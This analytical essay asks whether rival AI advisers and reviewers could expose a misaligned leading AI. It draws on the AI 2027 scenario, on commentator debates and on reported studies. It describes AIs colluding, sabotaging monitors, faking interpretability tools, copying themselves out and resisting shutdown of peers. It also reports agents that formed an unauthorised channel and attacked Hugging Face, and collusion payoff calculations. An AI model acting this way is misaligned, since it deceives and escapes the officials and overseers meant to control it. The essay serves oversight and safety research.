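The condition fails when all the advisers share a bias. Suppose three AIs are sponsored by the makers of three different drugs, and each rates its sponsor's drug three points too high. Averaging their ratings gives every drug one extra point, so the drugs are still ranked correctly. But if the best treatment is exercise, it gets no extra points, and no weighting of the three AIs removes the bias against it. Officials could have the same problem if every AI they can buy comes from a company that profits when governments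 use more AI, and collusion among the advisers would make it worse.

Comparing advisers reveals contradictions. If one says that a safety test is sound and another says it is flawed, the official knows that at least one is wrong, though not which. Comparison can also reveal omissions, which an assistant that only monitors a conversation would miss. Suppose each of three advisers has a 50% chance of leaving a treaty off its list of options. All three will leave it out one time in eight if their omissions are independent, but half the time if the omissions come from something in their shared training.

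Consulting several AI advisers can't reveal an error they all make, and it doesn't help with a question nobody asks. An official who asks three AIs how to stay ahead of China may get three excellent answers and never consider whether an AI should be designing its own successor.

### Separating advice from review

The most direct safeguard is to buy an official's daily adviser from one company and the system that checks its advice or summarises objections to it from another. The second system would need the original documents, because if it worked from the adviser's summaries it would miss whatever they left out. Rushing similarly recommends using AIs with conflicting goals to catch each other's lies. He would also avoid large memories shared across government, because they would let copies of one AI coordinate. Without them, however, advisers would be less useful because they would know less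 about what other departments are doing.

Critics also need a way to reach officials without going through an AI filter. A government could let inspectors and safety researchers send a limited number of warnings each month to a human who must read them and pass them on. Without the limit, the channel would fill up like any other inbox. But outsiders would still need one of the permitted senders to vouch for them.

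Staff could also check the filter by reading a random sample of what it left out. Suppose they read 20 of these items a week and one in 50 is an important warning. They would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one warning within eight weeks. If only one item in 1,000 is an important warning, the chance falls to about 15%. Random checks can catch an adviser that habitually hides criticism, but will probably miss one that hides a single memo.

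All of this takes time, and Rushing worries that officials who treat their AI as an adversary will lose out to those who trust theirs. Officials could instead get a second opinion only when it seems necessary. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, people who chose to ask for one followed wrong advice less often without rejecting good advice more often, though only when the second source usually agreed with the AI. But an official whom Agent-5 has misled feels no need to ask. It would be safer to set in advance which decisions require review, such as giving an AI new powers or dismissing somebody who oversees it.

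Limiting review to such decisions also saves time. If an official makes 100 decisions a week and each review takes two hours, reviewing everything takes 200 hours, while reviewing two decisions takes four. If the rule applies to every official, nobody falls behind a colleague by following it. The rule would still slow the government down relative to China, and in the race ending, the President has already refused to slow down for that reason. An adviser could also avoid review by breaking a large decision into small ones that don't require it.

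## Whether the opponents' AI would serve its users

Buying a second AI to check the first protects an official only if the second AI works for him. It might not if Agent-5 designed it, if its developer made the same mistakes as OpenBrain, or if it has made a deal with Agent-5. *AI 2027* has an example of each. Buying from another company avoids a shared design, but it doesn't guarantee better training and can't prevent a deal.

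### Tools that Agent-5 designed

In *AI 2027*, many people in government, the media, the military and business who can't talk to Agent-5 directly choose from a growing range of excellent software and "mini-AIs" that Agent-5 has designed. A newspaper might well buy one of these mini-AIs to help investigate OpenBrain, and the AI could be reliable on every story except that investigation.

OpenBrain's own safeguards have the same weakness. The company uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor Agent-5. But Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete, Agent-4 created Agent-5 and is colluding with it, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system and is trying to sabotage it. An official who asked about safety would hear the true but misleading answer that three other models were monitoring Agent-5.

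An older model from the same company can still be useful. Agent-3 helps catch Agent-4 in September, and after the Committee's vote the weaker AIs still understand some of Agent-4's research and flag some of its lies. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe Agent-3 as misaligned but not adversarially so. It is dishonest when that makes it look good, but it has no long-term plan that depends on protecting Agent-4. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post noted that OpenBrain might never catch Agent-4 if the older models colluded with it.

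The leading AI might also distrust its own successor. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, gives a 21% chance that Agent-4 would believe, after a month's work, that it had aligned Agent-5 to itself well enough. Otherwise, he expects it to stall, perhaps by letting a flaw develop in Agent-5, reporting the flaw to the humans and proposing research to fix it. OpenBrain would then learn of the flaw from an AI with better access than any outsider, though that AI would be protecting its own position. Gatlen says his probabilities are intuitions.

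### A rival with the same faults

DeepCent-2 is somewhat related to Agent-5, though it isn't a copy. DeepCent built its earlier systems on a stolen copy of Agent-2 before it had to train its own. Abram Demski also pointed out that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another.

A bigger problem is that different companies may reward the same behaviour. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can check its AI's honesty only on a fairly narrow range of questions. On other questions, its training rewards answers that look honest. Any company that trained its AI this way could end up with a dishonest one, even if it shared no code or data with OpenBrain.

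Two misaligned AIs may have different goals. DeepCent-2's goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's, so it could gain by exposing Agent-5. But officials couldn't trust anything DeepCent-2 said, because a misaligned AI might also accuse a loyal competitor.

Suppose each of two AIs independently has a 50% chance of being misaligned. A loyal AI always detects a misaligned one and accuses it, but never accuses another loyal AI. A misaligned AI that is competing always accuses the other. If two misaligned AIs collude, both keep quiet.

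| What officials see | If misaligned AIs compete | If misaligned AIs collude |
|---|---|---|
| Each accuses the other | Each has a two-thirds chance of being misaligned | Exactly one is misaligned |
| Neither accuses the other | Both are loyal | There is a 50% chance that both are misaligned |

Mutual accusations are therefore useful even when officials can't tell who is right, because they show that at least one AI is misaligned. Silence is much less reassuring if misaligned AIs collude. If the two companies' methods are also so similar that both AIs are loyal or both are misaligned, officials will see silence either way. A real audit would also produce evidence that people could check, which matters more than who accuses whom.

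### The cost of making an AI trustworthy

Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would also have to build a trustworthy AI, which he thinks is unlikely in a race. He expects the "alignment tax", the extra work needed to make an advanced AI trustworthy, to set a company back by more than three months. Any company close enough to challenge OpenBrain would then have skipped this work.

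Tom Davidson replied that a delay of six months seems fine, because rolling out physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. That may be a good answer for air filters and virus sensors, but it is less reassuring about persuasion, since Agent-5 wins over the government within a few months without building any factories. Davidson also thought that if defence works as well as Buterin hopes, it is much less worrying if only one laboratory solves alignment, which he considered a reason not to merge all the laboratories into one project.

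Nobody knows how large the tax would be. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the competitor that succeeds at alignment, Elaris Labs, spends 7% of its computing power on safety, while OpenBrain spends 3%. If the two had equal computing power, Elaris would have about 96% as much as OpenBrain left for everything else. If progress were proportional to computing power, Elaris would lose only about two weeks of progress a year.

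Giving up a powerful method could be a far greater disadvantage. OpenBrain lets its AI reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read. Elaris finds that this makes bad behaviour harder to catch, so it keeps its own AI reasoning in text and falls behind. It catches up in the story because research by NeuroMorph, another competitor, lets it use neuralese without the bad behaviour. If nobody had found a safe version of the method, Elaris would have had to choose between competing and being trustworthy. The scenario's author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project team, and that this is partly why Elaris succeeds.

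### Whether AIs would deal with each other or with humans

In the race ending, the deal between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 affects what both governments are told. Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Both countries give their AI more military power and arm rapidly, so each can see the other becoming more dangerous.

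In 2029 the AIs propose peace. They jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, that will supposedly serve both countries, and each country gradually replaces its existing AI with it. The arrangement partly enforces itself, because a country that broke the agreement 30% of the way through the change would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. But Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs' goals that leaves out human interests, and neither government has an AI that will point this out.

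Gatlen finds the deal implausible. DeepCent's AI is much less capable than Agent-5, so it couldn't easily check whether Agent-5 was cheating in the design of Consensus-1. He compares the situation to a market in which buyers can't see a product's faults. Merging two sets of values could also be slow, and the humans might notice in the meantime. He gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy.

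He considers a lottery as a simpler alternative. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, leave Agent-5 in control 40% of the time and DeepCent's AI in control 10% of the time. Both would do better by agreeing to delete one at random, with Agent-5 surviving 80% of the time. But no stronger party exists to make the loser accept the result.

His objections are strong against a merger but weaker against an agreement to keep quiet, which is all Agent-5 needs while it is still winning over officials. Neither AI would have to change its values, and each would soon find out if the other broke the agreement by accusing it publicly. Suppose silence is worth 1 unit a month to DeepCent-2, while exposing Agent-5 is worth 5 units once and ends the agreement. DeepCent-2 then does better by staying silent if it expects the agreement to last more than five months. An AI that was falling behind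 quickly and expected Agent-5 to stop needing its silence would have more reason to expose Agent-5.

In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Davidson and Lukas Finnveden argued about whether misaligned AIs would rather deal with each other or with humans. Finnveden thought that even AIs with entirely separate histories might all turn out misaligned, and then collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't team up with some group of humans instead. A single AI that sided with the humans could inform on all the others.

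Finnveden favoured offering AIs deals, but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought very capable AIs would probably find ways to communicate with each other, and that humans were unlikely to credibly offer them a large share of future resources. At some level of capability, humans would probably also be unable to judge which AIs were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge.

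Davidson saw no advantage for the AIs in communication, because they can talk to humans at least as easily as to each other. He thought humans had an advantage in making promises, because they can use legal institutions they are committed to upholding, whereas an AI that is breaking the law and lying to seize power gives its partners little reason to trust it. He compared this to revolutions, in which the winners often turn on each other. He also thought a small amount of resources might be enough for an AI that gains less and less from having more.

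Whether the AI sides with humans therefore depends heavily on its goals. Suppose other AIs offer it half of all resources if a takeover succeeds, which has a 60% chance, and humans offer it 1%, with a 90% chance that they keep their word. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount expects 30% from the takeover and 0.9% from the humans, so it joins the other AIs. If 1% would satisfy an AI 95% as much as half would, it expects 60% of the satisfaction of having half from the takeover and about 86% from the humans, so it sides with the humans.

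Finnveden's main reply was that humans were less than 50% likely to make a credible offer of a large share, even if such an offer would prevent a takeover. He also expected colluding AIs to make sure each kept some bargaining power afterwards, which would reduce their need to trust each other. Davidson accepted that humans might fail to make useful deals where very capable AIs would succeed, but noted that only a few people would have to agree to pay. Finnveden answered that a few people without a government behind them couldn't give an AI legal rights that others were unlikely to reverse, though a large bitcoin wallet might satisfy an AI with modest wants.

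They also disagreed about whether humans could tell who was right. Davidson imagined strong evidence that people could understand, such as an attempt by the AI to copy itself out of the company's computers, or experiments showing that it had known an answer and withheld it. Finnveden expected techniques like debate to stop working eventually, mainly because AIs may know things that humans cannot check. He also thought a false argument could be too complicated for anyone to show where it went wrong. Davidson conceded that a misaligned AI might choose only plans that were hard to expose, but pointed out that this would limit what it could do.

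An informer could still help by telling people what to test. Agent-5's fake interpretability tool passes every test OpenBrain gives it, but a rival AI that understood the trick might suggest a new test that the tool would fail. People could run the test without trusting the rival. Running the test is much easier than judging an argument about Agent-5's goals, but it requires access to Agent-5 and an official willing to order the test.

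DeepCent-2 would have trouble finding such an official. The people it could most easily inform are in Beijing, and American leaders had already ignored China's warnings in November 2027. Davidson's argument is stronger when the informer comes from an American company that Washington already deals with.

### The story of Elara-3 and Agent-4

Elaris's model, Elara-3, is that kind of rival. The story in which it challenges Agent-4 is not evidence, because its author chose the outcome, but it shows what a loyal rival would have to do.

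Elara-3 wins through testing rather than by being more persuasive. The President orders the two models to test each other, which gives the Department of Energy the complete memory and records of both. The department isolates the copies that do the testing from all the others to prevent collusion. In a week, these copies run hundreds of tests that humans would have needed months to devise. Without the order, Elara-3 would have had to argue about the other model without being able to examine it.

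Agent-4, the more capable of the two, still makes the results ambiguous, but the government shuts it down anyway. The experts have concluded that a misaligned model could probably resist any retraining, so the White House can't accept the kind of compromise that saves Agent-4 in the race ending.

Agent-4 then looks for officials who are easier to persuade. In China, DeepCent's model steers experts towards the view that America shut Agent-4 down for refusing to support American dominance. The Chinese government still stops using Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already copied itself elsewhere. In November it publishes itself online and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It admits that they have reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust America even less. It also offers to help them keep up. America threatens to sanction countries that host Agent-4, and offers the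 others a share of its computing power and access to Elara-3 if they allow inspections. More than a dozen countries refuse America's offer and start using Agent-4, at first for low-stakes tasks.

So Agent-4 gains ground only where officials lack a good alternative. Its pitch also works on governments that have heard the accusations, because they distrust the accuser. A loyal AI that belongs to one country may therefore be unable to warn another.

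The author lists advantages for each side. An aligned AI has:

- **Truth.** A false story eventually has holes in it, and Elara-3 can argue for its own alignment because it really is aligned.
- **Human support.** Once Americans trust Elara-3, the President gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power, and Elara-3 eventually overtakes the other AIs.

A misaligned AI has:

- **Freedom to do harm.** It can exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence. In propaganda, Agent-4 also ignores the law and doesn't have to be honest.
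- **No need for permission.** It can act immediately, while an aligned AI may have to ask humans first. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals, and governments then adopt it to fight crime.

Agent-4 can use its advantages from the first day, but an aligned AI can't count on human support until people recognise the truth. Elara-3 gets through the period before then because the White House acts on a probability instead of waiting for proof.

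At the end of the story, Agent-4 and DeepCent's model contact Elara-3, threaten to use the weapons they have built up, and propose to divide the universe beyond Earth. Elara-3 agrees to take a quarter on behalf of America and its allies. It reports the whole discussion to the White House, while the other two hide the division of resources from the governments they advise. Elara-3 therefore doesn't collude against its users. But all three AIs then advise every government to keep to the resulting arms treaty, so a leader who compared their advice would find no disagreement to investigate.

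Kokotajlo found these events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in his tabletop exercises. A reader objected that the public and the government would care much less than the story assumes. The reader expected evidence against Agent-4 to make headlines for only a day, and thought aligned AIs would have to become at least ten times as persuasive before people understood what was going on.

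### What AI agents have done so far

Experiments can't test superintelligent AIs, but they show that today's systems sometimes cooperate in ways nobody asked for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that AIs can collude when they have complementary interests that conflict with what humans want, as well as when competitors overcome their rivalry.

Collusion doesn't require malice either, since an agent that pursues a badly chosen goal could end up colluding. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) describes a simple case in which collusion helps the agents reach their goals and they lose something only if they are caught. Suppose an agent earns 10 by working normally and 12 by colluding, with a penalty of 5 if it is caught. Colluding openly leaves it with 7, while colluding secretly leaves it with 12 if no one notices. The agent therefore does better on average by colluding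 secretly than by working normally, as long as the chance of detection is below 40%.

Competing AI agents have cooperated to fix prices in a simulated market. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". Rivalry alone didn't prevent cooperation in this test, but agreeing on a price is much simpler than agreeing to deceive two governments for years.

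Agents can also find partners without an obvious invitation. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), AI agents recognised willing partners from clues in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without any instruction to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation still missed many of these contacts. A stricter monitor might catch more, but it could also flag legitimate teamwork. The same difficulty appears in *Colosseum* (2026), where a score of 2 out of 5 from an AI judge means coordination that could be normal cooperation. *Colosseum* tells some agents to form a secret coalition, so it tests whether they can collude, not whether they are inclined to.

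Competition authorities often break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, much like Davidson's idea of rewarding an AI that informs on the others. But *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet systematically understand how to adapt such methods to AI. A fine or a prison sentence would do little to deter an AI, and a promise not to shut it down may be unsafe to keep.

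Informing may also go against how current models behave. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which researchers at two Californian universities published in 2026, tested eight models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*, Toback (2026) describes one of its tasks, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to shut down a server, which would have deleted another AI. The models knew only about their past interactions with the other AI, and nobody told them to protect it. All eight sometimes did so anyway, by introducing errors, disabling the shutdown or trying to copy the other AI elsewhere.

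The rate reached 99% in the most extreme case. Protection was stronger when the other AI had been cooperative, but it also occurred when the model recognised that the other AI was uncooperative. This is a concern for anyone who relies on one AI to report another. However, a model that refuses an order to delete another AI might still report evidence that the other AI is deceiving people.

The largest real incident so far involved agents from a single developer. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.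 Of the 533 that had already been active on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined the attack.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test, and because they tended to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

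The 90% figure covers only agents that were already using the unauthorised board, at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten AI agents would join a conspiracy. Many of the agents using the board had tasks that were accidentally impossible, which gave them a shared reason to cheat. METR also relied heavily on AI to analyse the records and warns that this analysis was often unreliable. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

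Still, the incident is a strong reason not to have copies of an AI monitor it if they can communicate. Several different OpenAI models took part, so using another model from the same company as the monitor may not be enough.

The incident is much weaker evidence about how rivals would behave. The agents shared a developer, similar tasks and a common obstacle, and none of them had an obvious reason to want the others to fail. An Anthropic model testing an OpenAI model would have different training and could be explicitly told to find faults. The incident doesn't show that it would join in, though the price-fixing and peer-preservation results make it unsafe to assume that it wouldn't. A more direct test would give one company's model evidence that another company's model was deceiving its users, and see whether it reported the deception or cooperated with the other model.

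A large conspiracy also needs almost every member to keep quiet. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of telling a human, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one did. Copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent, because whatever stops one from telling may stop them all. A group of AIs from different developers is more likely to include one that would tell a human, though this helps only if somebody is ready to listen.

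## How lead time becomes a lead in persuasion

Even an AI that serves its user faithfully may be weaker than Agent-5 because it is older. The gap in capability depends on how many months OpenBrain is ahead of its closest competitor, how long opponents take to obtain and deploy the competitor's system, and how fast AI improves in the meantime. The gap in persuasiveness also depends on how much general improvement makes an AI more persuasive. People tend not to separate these factors when they say that a company is "six months ahead".

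### From months to capability

Suppose that capability doubles at regular intervals. Then

capability ratio = 2^((lead + deployment delay) / doubling time)

The lead is the time between OpenBrain finishing a system and a competitor finishing an equally good one. The deployment delay is the further time before an opponent, such as a watchdog, is using the competitor's system. It includes waiting for a public release, buying access, getting security approval and learning to use the system.

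If the lead is two months and the delay is four, the watchdog is six months behind. If AI capability doubles every four months, OpenBrain's AI is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable as the watchdog's. If it doubles every month, OpenBrain's AI is 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

| Lead plus delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
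| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |

A month of delay sets the watchdog back as much as a month of OpenBrain's lead. If the watchdog cut its delay from four months to one, the ratio would fall from 2.8 to 1.7, or from 64 to 8, even without a better model. OpenBrain also needs time to get its AI into government offices, so only the opponents' extra delay should count. If a government took as long to approve Agent-5 as it takes to approve other AIs, that part of the gap would disappear.

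The formula's main weakness is that "capability" has no natural unit. The usual stand-in is the length of task that an AI can complete by itself. In his July 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that this length doubles roughly every seven months, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at just over four months. But an AI that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long isn't necessarily 2.8 times as good at anything else.

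The figure of 64 probably also overstates the effect of faster research, because the competitor's research may speed up too. At a doubling time of four months, a two-month lead is half a doubling. If the doubling time falls to one month for both companies, the competitor makes up that half in two weeks. The watchdog's four months of buying, approval and training are mostly human work and may not shrink at all. The watchdog would then be four and a half months behind, and the ratio would be about 23, nearly all of it due to the four-month delay. This assumes that the competitor speeds up as much as OpenBrain, which is doubtful if OpenBrain's advantage is a better AI researcher.

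### From capability to persuasion

Nobody has measured how persuasive strength, as the contest formula defines it, grows with general capability. A simple assumption is that it grows as capability raised to some power e.

| e | Strength ratio when capability ratio is 2.8 | Strength ratio when capability ratio is 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 64 |

If e is 0.1, a 64-fold lead in capability makes the leader only one and a half times as strong a persuader. That is still a large advantage in a contest that reliably favours the stronger side. If r is 4, the leader has an 84% chance of winning, compared with 60% for a 2.8-fold lead in capability.

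There are reasons to expect a low e. In experiments, larger models have been only modestly more persuasive than smaller ones, and training for persuasion mattered more than size. An official can also read only so fast, and someone who already half agrees can't be persuaded much further.

But those experiments measured conversations with strangers, and Agent-5 persuades mainly by being useful. It predicts events, drafts plans that work, and builds tools. General capability helps with all of these, so e could be considerably higher for a daily adviser than for a chatbot arguing about a policy.

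A company's lead in persuasion could also grow suddenly. To expose Agent-5's fake interpretability tool, an opponent's AI has to devise a test that the tool fails. An AI that falls slightly short of this is no more useful than one that falls far short, so a small lead in capability could determine whether the tool is exposed. A company might also find a new training method that makes its AI much more persuasive without making it better at anything else. It would then gain a persuasion lead suddenly, regardless of its lead time. Opponents could copy the method once they learned of it, but they would have little to learn from if the company kept both the method and the model to itself.

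### Whether six months is too long

Kokotajlo and Davidson's disagreement about lead time began with physical defences. Buterin had argued that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings. Kokotajlo agreed that a competitor with a trustworthy AI could block any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But he thought a six-month lead was probably too big, because the stronger AI might sabotage the defences or think of a strategy the defenders had missed. He preferred a lead of under three months, whereas Davidson thought six months was tolerable because physical construction is slow.

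Having a six-month lead instead of a three-month lead makes a modest difference if capability doubles every four months (2.8 times the rival's capability instead of 1.7) and an enormous one if it doubles every month (64 times instead of 8). Kokotajlo expects something closer to monthly doubling, which explains part of the disagreement. The rest comes from different estimates of how much time the defenders have.

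Persuading officials doesn't require building factories, so the defenders have much less time. A competitor six months behind would match the December 2027 version of Agent-5 in about June 2028. By then, officials would already be in the habit of accepting Agent-5's advice, and Agent-5 would have improved further.

Davidson's argument still has some force, because the AIs in the race ending don't kill people until mid-2030. Officials can change their minds until the AIs can do without humans, so an opponent who arrives in June 2028 has about two years to persuade them, if they are still persuadable by then.

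Kokotajlo doubted that America would build its military to withstand misalignment in all of OpenBrain's AIs. He reasoned that doing so would slow the country down against China, that the AIs would be superhuman at politics, and that the government had decided in late 2027 that the AIs were aligned and had seen only confirming evidence since. The last reason matters most for a late opponent. Suppose an official is 80% confident that Agent-5 is aligned, and each month of good service multiplies the odds by 1.2. After six months he is about 92% confident, and opponents need evidence three times as strong as they would have needed at the start to bring him to the same level of doubt.

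But opponents can use an older system while they wait for an equal one. An AI that is six months out of date but available in December may help them more than an equal one that arrives in June. During the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks Hugging Face's chief executive overstates what such tools can do, because attackers change tactics faster than defenders. Hugging Face did find a weaker system worth using, but that doesn't show the system could have stopped the attack alone, and hacking differs from persuasion.

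Governments can also shorten the delay by arranging for several AI suppliers in advance. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thought the American government might well want this for its military systems. A second supplier would already have security clearance and people who know how to use its system, so officials could get a second opinion on Agent-5 in days.

### When a lead grows by itself

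Buterin raised a related worry in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. If every AI improves exponentially, he said, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If improvement is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The worst case is a sudden leap, in which whoever makes some discovery first uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

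The formula shows why, assuming both companies follow the same path. With a fixed doubling time of four months, a two-month lead always gives a ratio of about 1.4. Now suppose the first doubling takes four months, the next two months, the next one month and the next two weeks. The ratio is still about 1.4 after four months, but it is 2 after six months, 2.8 after seven, and 4.8 after seven and a half. The competitor's chance of answering the leader's AI is disappearing, even though it stays only two months behind throughout.

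So far, progress looks steadier than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Capability could still be growing exponentially, because nobody knows how much more capable each extra point makes a model. But throughout this period, a two-month lead has meant a lead of roughly 2.3 points.

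The pace changed once, in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. In Epoch's data, no other company's reasoning model beat OpenAI's best until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more than six months later, at the end of March 2025.

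This is the closest recent equivalent to Buterin's sudden leap, and it is fairly reassuring. OpenAI did not use its discovery to make every later discovery first, and a competitor caught up. But humans were doing most of the research at the time, and six months is longer than the whole time Agent-5 takes to win over the government.

### The gaps at the end of 2026

The leading companies are now close together. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead in that period, at just over three months. These figures count models, not companies, so they make the companies look closer than they are whenever a company's new model replaces its own older one at the top. They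 also cover only models that Epoch could test.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. They matter to opponents because the developer can't withdraw them, read what users ask, or restrict which positions they can be used to argue for. Buterin thinks hostility to open models becomes riskier if safety depends on a balance of power, and Kokotajlo, who disputes much of his essay, agrees.

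Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because the frontier usually takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. In April, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier, which puts Kimi's lag between the four-month and seven-month figures. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, although the margin of error on Kimi's score reaches almost that high.

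The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap in hacking skills. In July, AISI put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for earlier models. None of these sources measured persuasion, and an opponent can't assume that the lag in persuasion matches the average.

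Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to train for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the four-month gap might be closer to eight months. But people who run private tests sometimes access Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may make the models perform worse than they otherwise would.

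The newest estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the Kimi model even beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. An American official who wouldn't trust a Chinese model could use Amazon's, but it is 84 days further behind. If capability doubles every four months, Ergo is about 1.6 times less capable than Kimi.

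### What companies keep to themselves

All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can use. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart by METR to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones, dating each internal model from when most employees could use it. Between late February and late September 2026, the average lead was about 5 points on an index similar to Epoch's. If a point on this index represents about as much progress as a point on Epoch's, that lead is a little over four months. One company over seven months is a small sample, but the result suggests that keeping models internal can put outsiders as far behind as using an open model does.

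A company can also give outsiders access in stages. OpenAI was warning about the unreleased GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026, according to Reuters. It released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the coming days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking capabilities. A newspaper that wanted Astra to write rebuttals was therefore at least a month behind OpenAI's staff, but perhaps only days behind the first organisations. A watchdog that needed the full hacking capabilities to examine suspicious software might still not have them.

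An AI company decides who gets access to a new model first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how selected partners used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. This is a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but a company whose own AI was under suspicion could use the same arrangement to delay its critics' access.

The table gives rough estimates of how far behind different opponents are. It assumes that the closest rival laboratory is two months behind, that companies keep new models to themselves for four months, that open models lag public ones by another four months, and that a watchdog needs one month to start using a model.

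| Opponent | Months behind | Capability ratio, doubling every 4 months | Strength ratio if e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory with its own internal model | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Watchdog with a public closed model | 5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Watchdog with an open model | 9 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

For now, these gaps support the symmetry claim, at least on access to comparable AI. A rival laboratory is nearly level, and even a watchdog with an open model is not hopelessly outmatched if e is small. But this result depends on the four-month doubling time. If capability doubled every month and nothing else changed, the watchdog with an open model would face a capability ratio of 512 and a strength ratio of 6.5.

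### What would reverse this

A merger could remove the best-placed opponent. If the laboratory two months behind the leader merged with it, and the next laboratory were six months behind, the leader's capability ratio to its closest rival would double from 1.4 to 2.8. American AI projects merge in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo imagines the same happening in the race ending. But a merger between two trailing companies can help the opposition. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, OpenBrain's rivals merge to combine their resources, and the merged company eventually takes the lead.

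Greater secrecy seems the most immediate risk, partly because companies may have good reasons for it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises Mills's article, adds that the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. One option under consideration is to offer them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, which would probably give a drug company access but might exclude a newspaper. Anthropic told Axios that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost, but that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe.

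Secrecy would also slow down open models. Some of their developers train them partly on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, which requires access to the stronger model. Competition discourages secrecy, because companies need revenue from customers to pay for their computing. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* predicts that a close race would bring powerful models to the public sooner, as happens in its story.

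Faster automated research would make every other gap matter more, because it shortens the doubling time. Secrecy and automation reinforce each other, since a company that does the research with its unreleased models gains from them before anyone outside can. Those models speed up the leader's research but not its competitors', so the competitors' lag in months could grow as well.

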